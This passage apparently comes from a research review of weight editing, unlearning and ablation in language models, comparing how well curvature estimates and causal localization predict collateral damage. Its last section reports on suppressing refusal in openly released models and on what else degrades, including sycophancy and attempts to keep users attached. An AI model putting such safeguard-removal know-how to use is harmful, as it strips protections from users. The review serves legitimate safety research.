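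Ikram and colleagues use a different approximation, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which keeps some of the interactions between weights in the same matrix. It needs only two smaller matrices, A and G. A is the average of aaᵀ over the activations a that enter the weight matrix, and G is the average of ggᵀ over the gradients g at its output. An eigenvector v of A and an eigenvector u of G define a component uvᵀ of the weights. The curvature of the loss along this component measures how sharply the loss rises when the component changes, and it is approximately the product of the two eigenvalues.

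A component can therefore have low curvature either because ordinary text rarely activates v or because u barely affects the final predictions. AlphaEdit considers only the activations. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, every change in AlphaEdit's exact null space also has zero curvature. Some zero-curvature changes lie outside that null space, so a curvature constraint allows more edits than AlphaEdit's does.

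### What the estimate leaves out

The formula measures how far predictions move, not how much worse they get. For a change in the loss itself, the slope is zero only if training has reached a minimum, and developers rarely train language models that far. Ikram and colleagues avoid this problem by using a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the first-order effect, so their formula is valid at any stage of training. But the first-order effect would show whether a small change makes a capability better or worse, so a curvature estimate can't predict which will happen.

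F also depends on the texts used to calculate it. Suppose one text in a thousand involves multiplication, and a weight has a Fisher value of 100 on those texts and zero on all others. Its average value is 0.1, so the weight looks safe to change.

Small samples seem to be enough for choosing edits. When Yang and colleagues varied the number of questions from 50 to 2,000, the average of the three editing scores stayed between 87.9 and 88.7. Ikram and colleagues found that as few as 100 texts preserved general abilities well, while using none damaged them heavily. Neither test varied the subject of the texts. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating F from examples of mathematical or logical reasoning to protect that ability. A developer could similarly calculate a separate F for each capability, such as arithmetic or coding, and forecast the damage to each.

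The estimate is also reliable only for small changes to the weights. For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers, and one weight sets the log-odds of the right one. At log-odds of 5, the model gives the right answer a probability of 99.3%, and the Fisher value is only 0.0066 because a small change barely affects such a confident prediction. If an edit lowers the weight by 10, the probability falls to 0.7%. The formula predicts a shift of 0.33, but the actual shift is 4.93. The estimate can therefore greatly understate how much a large edit will damage a skill that the model performs with high confidence.

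The estimate may stay usable for longer than this suggests if the edits are small. Yang and colleagues recalculated the Fisher values after 1,000 edits, and their ranking correlated with the original at 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the layer. However, they made these edits with FisherEdit, which is designed to avoid the most sensitive weights.

### Does curvature identify safe changes?

Ikram and colleagues began with a classifier small enough to calculate the second derivatives of its loss exactly. They trained it to recognize handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, then trained it on pictures of clothing while restricting updates to directions that seemed safe for digit recognition. Exact second derivatives gave the best balance between performance on digits and on clothing. The K-FAC approximation came reasonably close, while directions chosen from activations alone did worse. They recalculated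 the safe directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, because the estimate becomes less accurate as the weights change.

CrispEdit, a method for language models, fine-tunes five MLP matrices on the new facts and removes the high-curvature part of each update. The table compares the unedited Llama-3-8B with the same model after 3,000 edits by CrispEdit and by each of three other methods. An edit succeeds if the model produces the new answer when generating text freely, which is harder than assigning it a higher probability than the old answer. Adam-NSCL fine-tunes the model while avoiding changes along the directions where activations are most concentrated. All figures are percentages.

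| Method | Edit success | MMLU | GSM8K | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 1.9 | 69.2 | 39.5 | 29.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| CrispEdit | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 |

CrispEdit inserted more facts than AlphaEdit and did less damage, so fewer successful edits can't explain its advantage. Its apparent gain on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, may be chance, because all the GSM8K scores fall on half points, which suggests a test of about 200 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning and Adam-NSCL left the MMLU score almost unchanged but cut the GSM8K score by between a third and a half, which again shows that MMLU can miss serious damage.

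Yang and colleagues tested whether the Fisher values matter in FisherEdit. On Llama-3-8B, giving every weight the same value lowered the neighborhood score from 75.7% to 72.2%. Replacing only the highest 1% of values with a typical one lowered the score to 74.0%, nearly half of that drop, so a small share of the weights accounts for much of the benefit.

FisherEdit's advantage over AlphaEdit is smaller. Across three random orderings of the edits, the two methods had almost the same neighborhood scores, at 73.9% and 73.8%. FisherEdit was ahead mainly on reworded questions.

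These experiments show that curvature helps in choosing an edit. Predicting the damage from a removal already chosen is a different task, and the best evidence on it comes from a removal that seemed unrelated to the skills it harmed.

### Deleting memorized text and losing arithmetic

The OLMo-2 edit that lowered mathematics scores but not computer science scores was based on curvature. Merullo and colleagues ran the model on about 20 million tokens and used K-FAC to split several MLP matrices into components. In layers 23 to 25, they kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

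A model's loss on a memorized passage is very sensitive to small weight changes, but the sensitive direction differs from passage to passage. Averaged over millions of tokens, the curvature in each of these directions is low, as with the multiplication weight above, so low-curvature components are a reasonable place to look for memorized text. Components that many texts share have moderate curvature on each of those texts, so their average stays high.

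In the version with seven billion parameters, the edit almost eliminated recitation. A version with one billion gave a similar result, with exact recitation falling from 98.5% to 2.8%. The larger model's other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
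| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7% on GSM8K and from 29.2% to 11.6% on a harder set of arithmetic problems, but rose from 76.4% to 81.2% on true-or-false logic expressions. In tests of factual recall, the model remained about as good at naming a country's largest city, but its score for naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%. Facts of the second kind come up much less often in training text.

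General disruption can't explain this pattern. The rival method, BalancedSubnet, increased perplexity slightly more but lowered GSM8K accuracy only to 61.0%. Its worst damage was to sorting words alphabetically, where accuracy fell from 13.6% to 0.4%. The curvature edit had no effect on that task. BalancedSubnet left much more memorized text in place, so the two removals weren't equal, but they clearly harmed different skills.

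The loss of arithmetic could also have been predicted from the original model, before any edit. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly the activations from each task engaged the components with the highest and lowest curvature. Simple sums and trivia questions relied on the low-curvature components much as memorized passages did. Logic expressions and questions that supplied the relevant fact relied on them far less. This ordering closely matched the size of each task's loss after the edit.

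Topic similarity would not have given this warning. Arithmetic has little in common with historical quotations or web passages, and computer science is much closer to mathematics than either of those. The average Fisher estimate would also have been misleading, because it would have rated the deleted components as the least important. The useful measurement was specific to each task and to the components the edit would delete.

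The evidence is still limited, because Merullo and colleagues illustrate the match with four tasks and don't report how accurately it would predict losses on new ones. They also can't tell whether the model had memorized its sums or calculates them with precise, rarely used mechanisms, though the forecast doesn't depend on which is true.

CrispEdit seems to contradict this result, because it confined its edits to low-curvature directions and left arithmetic intact. The likely explanation is that CrispEdit added just enough to different matrices to insert 3,000 facts, while Merullo and colleagues deleted everything their matrices stored in those directions. Removing a behavior is usually closer to deletion, so a developer should measure what the components to be removed contribute to each skill rather than rely on their average curvature.

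## Causal localization: whether finding a behavior's parts predicts what removal breaks

Many researchers use ablations and other causal experiments to locate a behavior before removing it, expecting that a removal confined to the right place will do little harm elsewhere. The argument has four premises:

1. The behavior depends on a limited set of parts, such as a few layers or attention heads.
2. Causal experiments on the intact model can identify these parts.
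3. Removing or rewriting these parts removes the behavior.
4. Other abilities depend on other parts, so they survive.

Predicting that removing a behavior will spare other abilities assumes that those abilities depend on different parts of the model. Locating the behavior doesn't establish this. An experiment that locates the attention heads behind flattery measures only flattery, so it wouldn't show whether the same heads also help with arithmetic.

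### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing is the method that Meng and colleagues used to choose which layers ROME should edit. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Run the prompt again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
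3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, put back the activation saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute from it as usual.
4. Record how much of the lost probability returns.
5. Do the same for every token and every layer.

The score for each position is

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.47, the score would be 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51. In practice, researchers restore several neighboring layers at once, and Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five layers.

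A high score shows that an activation carries enough information to recover the answer when noise is added to the subject. The model may not need that activation, because other layers might supply the same information. The score also doesn't measure what else the layer's weights do.

### Tracing and the success of edits

In a study by Hase and colleagues, causal tracing scores, which are meant to show where a model stores a fact, barely helped predict how well edits at a given layer would work. The study traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at each of nine layers, and measured how far the new answer's probability rose. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with higher tracing scores were slightly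 harder to change (a correlation of −0.13).

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variance must therefore come from the difference between that layer and the others, which left tracing little to explain. But tracing did no better where more variation remained. When they erased facts by fine-tuning a single layer, the choice of layer explained 64.3% of the variance and tracing added 0.3 points. Across five kinds of edit and four methods, tracing added at most 3.2 points, in an artificial task with the same noisy input as tracing itself. It also added almost nothing for the 74 facts whose tracing scores were concentrated in a few layers.

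Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so editing a fact in one layer can override what the others contribute. The edit can therefore succeed even if the model didn't store the fact in that layer.

These results are about whether edits worked, but the same experiment also tested neighborhood scores, which are closer to collateral damage. With ROME, layer choice explained 1.1% of the variance in these scores, and adding tracing raised the total to 1.5%. For erasing facts, layer choice explained between 1% and 5%, depending on the method, and tracing added less than one percentage point. So neither the layer nor the tracing score predicted which edits would also affect similar subjects. The key overlap in ROME's formula varies between pairs of subjects, but Hase and colleagues didn't test it as a predictor.

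They also checked how well the edited models predicted the original model's descriptions of the edited subject. Editing later layers generally damaged these predictions less, which was mostly the reverse of the pattern for their other scores. The best layer for changing one fact about a subject may therefore be a poor choice for preserving the model's other knowledge of that subject.

### Does location matter for unlearning?

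Localized unlearning restricts training to the weights that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the assumption that removing knowledge effectively depends on changing particular parameters, and concluded that it does not hold.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found that location does matter, with stark differences in results between ways of choosing components. Tracing methods look for components with a large effect on the output. Their alternative targets the MLP layers where the model seems to look a fact up. For facts about athletes, they found these layers by training probes to predict the athlete's sport from the activations at different depths. They reasoned that if the lookup still happens, the fact remains in the residual stream, and an attacker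 may find another way to extract it.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) locates vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Standard unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while directly ablating them removed the associated knowledge and made adversarial prompts less effective. Both results mainly concern how thoroughly the knowledge is removed rather than what else the model loses.

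These conflicting results are hard to reconcile because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given fact. When localized unlearning fails, the method may have picked the wrong weights, or the choice of weights may not matter. Comparing two localization methods shows only whether they agree, not whether either found the right weights.

### A model with known storage locations

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this problem by choosing which weights would store the facts before training the model on them. They continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training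 on ordinary text could change every weight.

They then tried to remove the details of people in three groups and keep those of people in the other three. They scored each method's precision as the estimated probability that a random weight from the correct set showed more sign of targeted change than a random weight from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. They tried several ways of measuring the change and reported the best score for each method.

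For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO was the most precise of the three existing methods the researchers tested, with a score of 0.515. They restricted a fourth method, OracleGrad, to the correct weights, whose location they knew, and it scored 0.915. The table shows the percentage of personal-information tokens that the smaller model still reproduced after unlearning. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change.

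| Method | Emails to forget | Emails to keep | Birth cities to forget | Birth cities to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 56.6 | 85.1 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 6.8 | 72.7 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

OracleGrad did best overall, but imprecise methods sometimes performed as well. SimNPO preserved every email address it was supposed to keep, although it reduced general ability more than the other methods. MemFlex matched OracleGrad on birth cities. Changing the right weights therefore wasn't necessary for preserving the facts meant to be kept.

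The benefit of precision was clearer when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten details. They fine-tuned each model on other people's details, then prompted it up to 200 times about each forgotten person. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack just as well as OracleGrad for phone numbers and driver's license numbers.

OracleGrad also has a different training objective from SimNPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. A better control would run OracleGrad's objective on an equally large random set of weights. *LACUNA* doesn't test causal tracing directly either, because Boglioni and colleagues didn't run it and relied on earlier work to choose the layers that AlphaEdit edits. And a model trained in the ordinary way may spread a fact over far more of its weights, leaving no small set to find.

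### Circuits that move during training

Even an accurate account of which parts of a model produce a behavior can become outdated during unlearning. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that roughly reproduces the model's output on a task. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification, while trying to preserve accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They recomputed each task's circuit throughout training and measured how much each connection's causal effect had changed.

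The circuits moved considerably, even for a task the model already did well. Attention components shifted more than MLP components. Chen and colleagues associate attention with skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and MLPs with stored knowledge. They conclude that a map of a skill goes out of date sooner than a map of stored knowledge.

They then tested whether the original circuit was a good guide to which weights to train. For arithmetic, they compared training the whole model, training only the 800 components in the circuit, and training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. Training only the circuit gave better accuracy than training everything, but no substantial advantage over training the random components, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer weights. Using the circuit from a fine-tuned model worked much better, but finding that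 circuit requires fine-tuning the model first.

Chen and colleagues made the same comparison for unlearning, removing hazardous biology knowledge in one case and the skill of continuing repeated patterns in the other. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Weights trained | Error on the target | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5 | 46.7 |
| Biology | Random components | 71.6 | 44.1 |
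| Biology | Original circuit | 73.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated patterns | All | 87.3 | 32.4 |
| Repeated patterns | Random components | 95.2 | 35.9 |
| Repeated patterns | Original circuit | 95.5 | 36.7 |

Choosing the circuit instead of random components preserved 1.6 points more accuracy when the target was biology and 0.8 points more when it was the pattern skill. It also removed slightly more of both targets. This fits the idea that localization is more useful for knowledge than for skills, but the differences are small. Refusal and flattery may be more like skills, though Chen and colleagues didn't test either. Moving circuits are mainly a problem for unlearning, because ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

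### Searching for cuts that spare other text

In *Circuit Breaking*, an early success, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) searched for a removal that would do little damage instead of locating the behavior first. They represented GPT-2 Small as a graph with 11,611 connections between its attention heads, MLPs, input and output. Cutting a connection stops one component from receiving another's output, while the rest of the model still receives it, so it is more selective than ablating a whole component.

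They gave every connection an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, and trained the strengths to make toxic text less likely while keeping ordinary web text likely. A penalty discouraged unnecessary cuts, and training ended with 12 connections cut. On the prompts that had provoked the most toxic output, the average toxicity score fell from 0.944 to 0.567. Loss on ordinary text rose only from 4.264 to 4.280, a perplexity increase of about 1.6%.

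Fine-tuning with a similar objective reduced the toxicity score to 0.008 and slightly improved the loss on ordinary text. But when ordinary text followed toxic text, fine-tuning raised the model's loss from 4.617 to 7.402, while the 12 cuts raised it only to 4.623. This comparison favors the cuts because they removed much less toxicity. Li and colleagues measured damage only as loss on text, which can miss specific failures such as the arithmetic errors in the edited OLMo-2.

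*SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) used a similar search to remove whole capabilities from Llama-3.2-1B. The method adds a trainable rank-2 change to each weight matrix, which can alter the matrix's output along only two directions. Training pushes the model to give right and wrong answers equal probability on the target task. A penalty keeps the change from affecting activations on general text.

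For comparison, they used each of eight existing methods to choose ten important components, then disrupted those components with noise. The table shows results for one target task, in which the model must identify which of two people in a sentence received something. The last column is average accuracy across 24 tasks.

| Method | Target accuracy lost (points) | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
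|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 11.1 | 50 |
| Attribution patching | 30 | 19.7 | 25 |
| Information theory | 30 | 68.4 | 4 |
| Probing | 30 | 83.5 | 3 |
| Causal tracing | 38 | 104 | 4 |
| SCALPEL | 43 | 11.2 | 49 |

SCALPEL removed the most and did the least damage, but it differed from the other methods in both where and how it changed the model. Only SCALPEL had a training signal for preserving general text, while the others added noise to everything a component does.

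The comparisons among the other methods are fairer because they all used noise. Three of them each reduced accuracy on this task by 30 points. Of these, attribution patching, which swaps activations between runs to estimate their effects, preserved much more general ability than the two methods that only analyze activations. But on analogical reasoning, where five methods each reduced target accuracy by five points, attribution patching left an average accuracy of 46%, compared with 49% for logit lens, which only reads out what each layer would predict. Causal evidence about the target therefore didn't reliably identify the safest components to disrupt.

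### Self-repair

Ablating one part at a time can also mislead researchers about which parts matter, because later layers may make up for the missing part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance by its direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's chosen word. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output with its output for a different prompt and let the later layers respond.

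For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt everything downstream. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 began to contribute much more. They call this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally push the chosen word's score down, pushed it down less after the ablation.

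Suppose layer 18 adds 4 to the score, layer 20 adds 1 and a late MLP subtracts 2, for a total of 3. After the ablation, layer 20 adds 3 and the MLP subtracts only 1, so the total is 2. The direct effect of layer 18 is 4, but removing it costs only 1. (These numbers are invented.)

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes more than making up for the loss. Part of it came from the final rescaling of the residual stream, which enlarges what remains when ablating a head makes the stream shorter. Another part came from a few neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when the head is gone.

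The later layers compensate without retraining, by responding to the altered activations the first time the ablated model runs, unlike genetic compensation that evolves over generations. But as with backup genes, removing two parts together can cause damage that didn't appear when each was removed separately.

### Predicting ablations from other ablations

A better approach is to ablate many parts together and estimate what each contributes across different combinations. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, do this with a method called COAR. For a given input, it works as follows:

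1. Ablate a random set of components, such as 5% of them, and record how far the model prefers the right answer to the strongest wrong one.
2. Repeat this with tens of thousands of other random sets.
3. Use linear regression to give each component a weight, which estimates its contribution to that preference.
4. To predict the result of a new ablation, add up the weights of the components that remain, plus a constant.

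They tested the predictions on combinations they had not used to fit the regression. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 components, the predictions correlated with the real results at 0.66 when 5% of the components were missing. Adding up the effects of single ablations gave a correlation of 0.33. In two language models, with 1% to 5% of the components ablated, the predictions' correlations were 0.83 to 0.89 for GPT-2, tested on short stories, and 0.58 to 0.66 for Phi-2, tested on yes-or-no reading questions.

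Shah and colleagues also used the weights to choose which components to remove. They compared each component's contribution on the images they wanted the classifier to fail on with its contribution on other images. Ablating eight components reduced accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left accuracy on other classes roughly unchanged. In a hair-color classifier, however, ablating 26 components raised accuracy on the group it had classified least accurately from 47% to 85% but lowered overall test accuracy by 5%.

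The regression can still miss strong backups. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is 2 as long as either of two heads works, and 0 if both are removed. If each head is removed in a random 5% of runs, removing one lowers the preference by an average of only 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, because the other is usually still there. The regression would then predict a loss of 0.2 from removing both, but the real loss is 2. Larger random ablations would expose the backup more often, but would also disturb the rest of the model more.

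### From locating a behavior to forecasting damage

Tracing scores and direct effects show where information is present in the intact model and which parts write the answer, but they did not reliably predict damage in these experiments. Testing other tasks after an ablation does measure damage, but because of self-repair, the effects of separate ablations may not sum to the effect of doing them together. COAR has the best evidence for predicting the effects of new ablations because it learns from combinations of them. However, it needed 50,000 to 200,000 trial runs per input in these experiments, whereas the propagation forecast for steering uses only the unmodified model.

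Any causal forecast of damage also has to include the capabilities the developer wants to keep. Chen and colleagues counted conflicts between the circuit for the target and the circuit for OpenBookQA, and their results hint at how a measure of overlap might work. For both biology and repeated patterns, the model with the fewest conflicts after unlearning had the highest OpenBookQA accuracy, and the one with the most had the lowest. But there were only three models per target, and the conflicts were counted after unlearning. Before unlearning, all three models had the same circuits, so the count couldn't have ranked them.

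If a developer has already decided which heads to ablate, it is easier to ablate them in a copy of the model and test it than to fit a regression. Component attribution becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of combinations to choose from. A developer could estimate each head's contribution to flattery, arithmetic and coding, look for a set that matters only to flattery, and then test that set as a whole in case it includes both a head and its backup.

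## Whether removing safety training costs capability

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can alter them, including to undo safety training. One hopeful argument holds that this would partly defeat its own purpose. It has three steps:

1. Safety training relies on the same parts of a model as general ability.
2. Removing it therefore damages general ability.
3. A damaged model is less useful for harmful purposes, so removal is partly self-limiting.

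The argument treats three separate questions as one: whether people can remove safety behavior, how much ability the model loses, and whether the loss would deter anyone. Researchers have answered the first question for refusal, the most visible result of safety training, by suppressing it in many openly released models, though less reliably in some than in others. But refusal is only one result of safety training. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that finding a few components behind refusal doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

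The evidence on the second question is mixed, and there is hardly any on the third.

### Looking for a separate safety subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched for a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion parameters. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations. If safety had its own subspace, developers could protect it during later training, and losing it should leave other abilities intact.

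They compared weight updates, the differences between a model's weights before and after some training. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits an update into directions and ranks them by size. For each update, they kept just enough of the top directions to account for a chosen share of its squared size. If V and W are two updates, and the columns of Q_V and Q_W hold the k_V and k_W directions kept from each, the Mode Subspace Overlap is

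MSO = ‖Q_VᵀQ_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W)

Each entry of Q_VᵀQ_W is the cosine between a direction from one update and a direction from the other, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared cosines. The result is 0 if every pair of directions is orthogonal, and 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one.

Large subspaces overlap a good deal by chance. In d dimensions, two random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so the k_V × k_W pairs add up to k_Vk_W/d on average. Dividing by the smaller of k_V and k_W leaves a random baseline of

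max(k_V, k_W) / d

With 200 and 300 directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the baseline is 0.3, so a measured overlap of 0.35 would be barely above chance.

Ponkshe and colleagues calculated the overlap between three updates: the original alignment training, later training on mathematics problems, and later training on harmful answers. Alignment and harmful training push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had a subspace of its own, their updates should overlap most. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. In models trained only for safety, the safety update overlapped far more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one.

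They also trained models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers, then tried to filter the harmful part out of the update. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the unfiltered training raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and a harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. Filtering lowered accuracy along with harmfulness. Removing the main directions of alignment training reduced mathematics accuracy more than removing random directions did, but reduced harmfulness by about the same amount.

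The activations showed no separate region either. Two collections of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with mathematics prompts.

These results are good evidence against a large safety subspace, but they could miss a small one. Suppose two updates each have 200 main directions and share 199 of them. Their overlap would be 0.995, yet the one direction they don't share could control refusal. This is realistic because researchers have suppressed refusal in many models by acting on a single direction.

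### Why shared directions need not mean damage

With weight matrices stored in the usual way, the overlap measure compares the directions in which two updates change a matrix's output, but not the inputs that trigger the change. Even a complete overlap would therefore not show that removing safety training harms anything else.

In an invented example, a matrix has two inputs and one output. Safety training adds (3, 0) to its weights, and mathematics training adds (0, 2). Both updates change the same output, so their output overlap is 1. But undoing the safety update doesn't change the output for a mathematics problem with the input (0, 1), because the update only affects the first input's weight. Damage also depends on whether the inputs overlap and on what later layers do with the output.

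Removing safety training might also improve a model when the same parts serve both safety and helpfulness. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared versions of a model trained for safety with versions trained for helpfulness, and found that largely the same neurons mattered for both. In three comparisons, copying the activations of these shared neurons from the helpful version into the safe one raised helpfulness by 2.1 to 9.3 points and lowered safety by 2.8 to 9.7 points.

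The paper's explanation is that safety and helpfulness need different activation patterns from the same neurons. If so, moving those neurons away from safety makes the model more helpful, which is the opposite of the self-limiting argument's second step. But the model may only become more willing to answer, not more capable.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that deactivating the neurons most important for reasoning greatly reduced performance on reasoning tasks but had almost no effect on safety tasks. The paper concludes that current safety training mostly teaches a shallow habit of refusing that does not depend on reasoning about harm.

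There are two reasons for caution. The safety task was much easier than the reasoning task, so it may have survived damage that a harder task would not. The experiment also tested only whether refusal works without the reasoning neurons. Even if it does, suppressing refusal could still disturb reasoning, just as steering one behavior can affect a second when steering the second doesn't affect the first.

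### What models lost along with refusal

Three papers have measured other abilities after suppressing refusal. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested six models on 1,000 MMLU questions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It used AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) covered a much wider range of behaviors in three small models.

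| | Nguyen and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Siu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 8 to 32 billion | 7 to 20 billion | 2 to 8 billion |
| Tests of ability | MMLU | AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, BBEH Mini | GPQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Form of answer | A letter, within four tokens | A long chain of thought, then an answer | A single token |
| Change in ability | Between −2.1 and +0.7 points | Lower in 10 of 12 comparisons, typically by 5–30% of the original score | About 0.9 points |
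| Compared with | The original model and a random change | The original model | The original model |

MMLU scores changed by less than one point for five of the six models. The sixth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while a random change of the same kind left it at 74.8%. With 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so even this drop could be due to chance. The result for Gemma-3-12B is weak evidence because the intervention hardly reduced its refusals.

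The losses in the reasoning models were larger but less certain. Yamaguchi and colleagues plot error bars of one standard error. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a model that solves half of them in a single attempt has a standard error of about nine points. A fall from 50% to 40%, a relative loss of 20%, is only slightly larger than that. The consistency of the losses is better evidence. If losses and gains were equally likely in each comparison, ten or more losses out of 12 would occur about 2% of the time. But the comparisons aren't fully independent, because all three tests used the same four models, two of which learned from the same larger model.

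Siu and colleagues measured side effects as the square root of the average squared change in score, which gives a typical size regardless of sign. They also calculated how much of the squared change was for the worse. Their results for suppressing refusal were:

| Area | Typical change (points) | Share of squared change that was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 99% |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 92% |
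| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 30% |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | 72% |
| Bias | 2.8 | 88% |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 93% |

The social behaviors were sycophancy, favoring the developer's own products, posing as a human, and trying to keep users attached. Sycophancy and trying to keep users attached got worse most consistently. Moral judgment deteriorated badly in Llama-3.1-8B but hardly at all in Qwen-2.5-7B. Results on honesty and common misconceptions mostly improved.

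These figures average over five steering methods, three of which barely suppressed refusal. If those three changed nothing else either, the typical changes for the two effective methods would be √(5/2), or about 1.6, times as large, which is about 20 points for social behaviors and 1.4 for reasoning. The social figures are rougher than the others because another language model graded about 110 answers for each behavior, and it agreed less with human graders than it did on the other tests.

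Other behavior can also change while a model's MMLU score stays stable. Nguyen and colleagues induced their models to give harmful answers, then asked the models whether they had meant to. Qwen3-14B originally said it had intended 83.9% of its ordinary answers but only 42.1% of the induced ones. After it lost refusal, its MMLU score rose slightly, but it said it had intended 74.1% of its ordinary answers and 73.6% of the induced ones, so it no longer distinguished between them.

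A random change also eliminated this difference in Qwen3-14B, so its disappearance may have had little to do with refusal itself. The evidence is clearer for Gemma-3-27B, where removing refusal reduced the difference from 13.1 points to 2.4, but after random changes it averaged 17.6.

### Why the measurements disagree

The form of the answer probably explains much of the disagreement about reasoning. A model that answers with one letter has little opportunity to go wrong, while a long chain of thought can fail at any step. Suppose losing refusal raises the chance of a fatal error from 0.1% to 0.2% per step. A one-step answer then loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A 200-step solution succeeds 67% of the time instead of 82%, a relative loss of 18%. (The numbers are invented, and real models sometimes catch their own mistakes.)

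Subject matter is a less likely explanation, because both studies used GPQA questions. In *SteeringSafety*, by Siu and colleagues, GPQA was the one test that suppressing refusal hardly affected. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested reasoning models on a harder subset of GPQA, and the models generally did worse after losing refusal.

The choice of model can't fully explain the different results either, because Qwen3-8B appeared in two of the studies. Its MMLU score rose from 69.4% to 70.1% when it answered without a chain of thought. When it used a chain of thought, it must have lost accuracy on at least one of three harder tests, since only two of the 12 comparisons showed no loss.

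Some of the lost accuracy may come from reasoning that never reaches an answer. On harmful prompts, the share of the reasoning models' outputs that ran out of space before finishing was 0.3–2.4% before the intervention used in the ability tests and 2.4–4.1% after it. Another version of the intervention raised the share to about 40% in GPT-OSS-20B, where some chains of thought repeated endlessly or turned into gibberish. If the same thing happens on mathematics problems, a model could score lower without losing any mathematical knowledge.

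The studies also screened their interventions differently. Nguyen and colleagues and Siu and colleagues both rejected interventions that greatly changed the model's predictions on harmless text, though not in every case, so their results are for relatively gentle interventions. When Siu and colleagues dropped the screening, side effects often more than doubled. Yamaguchi and colleagues used a looser screen, which required coherent, complete answers.

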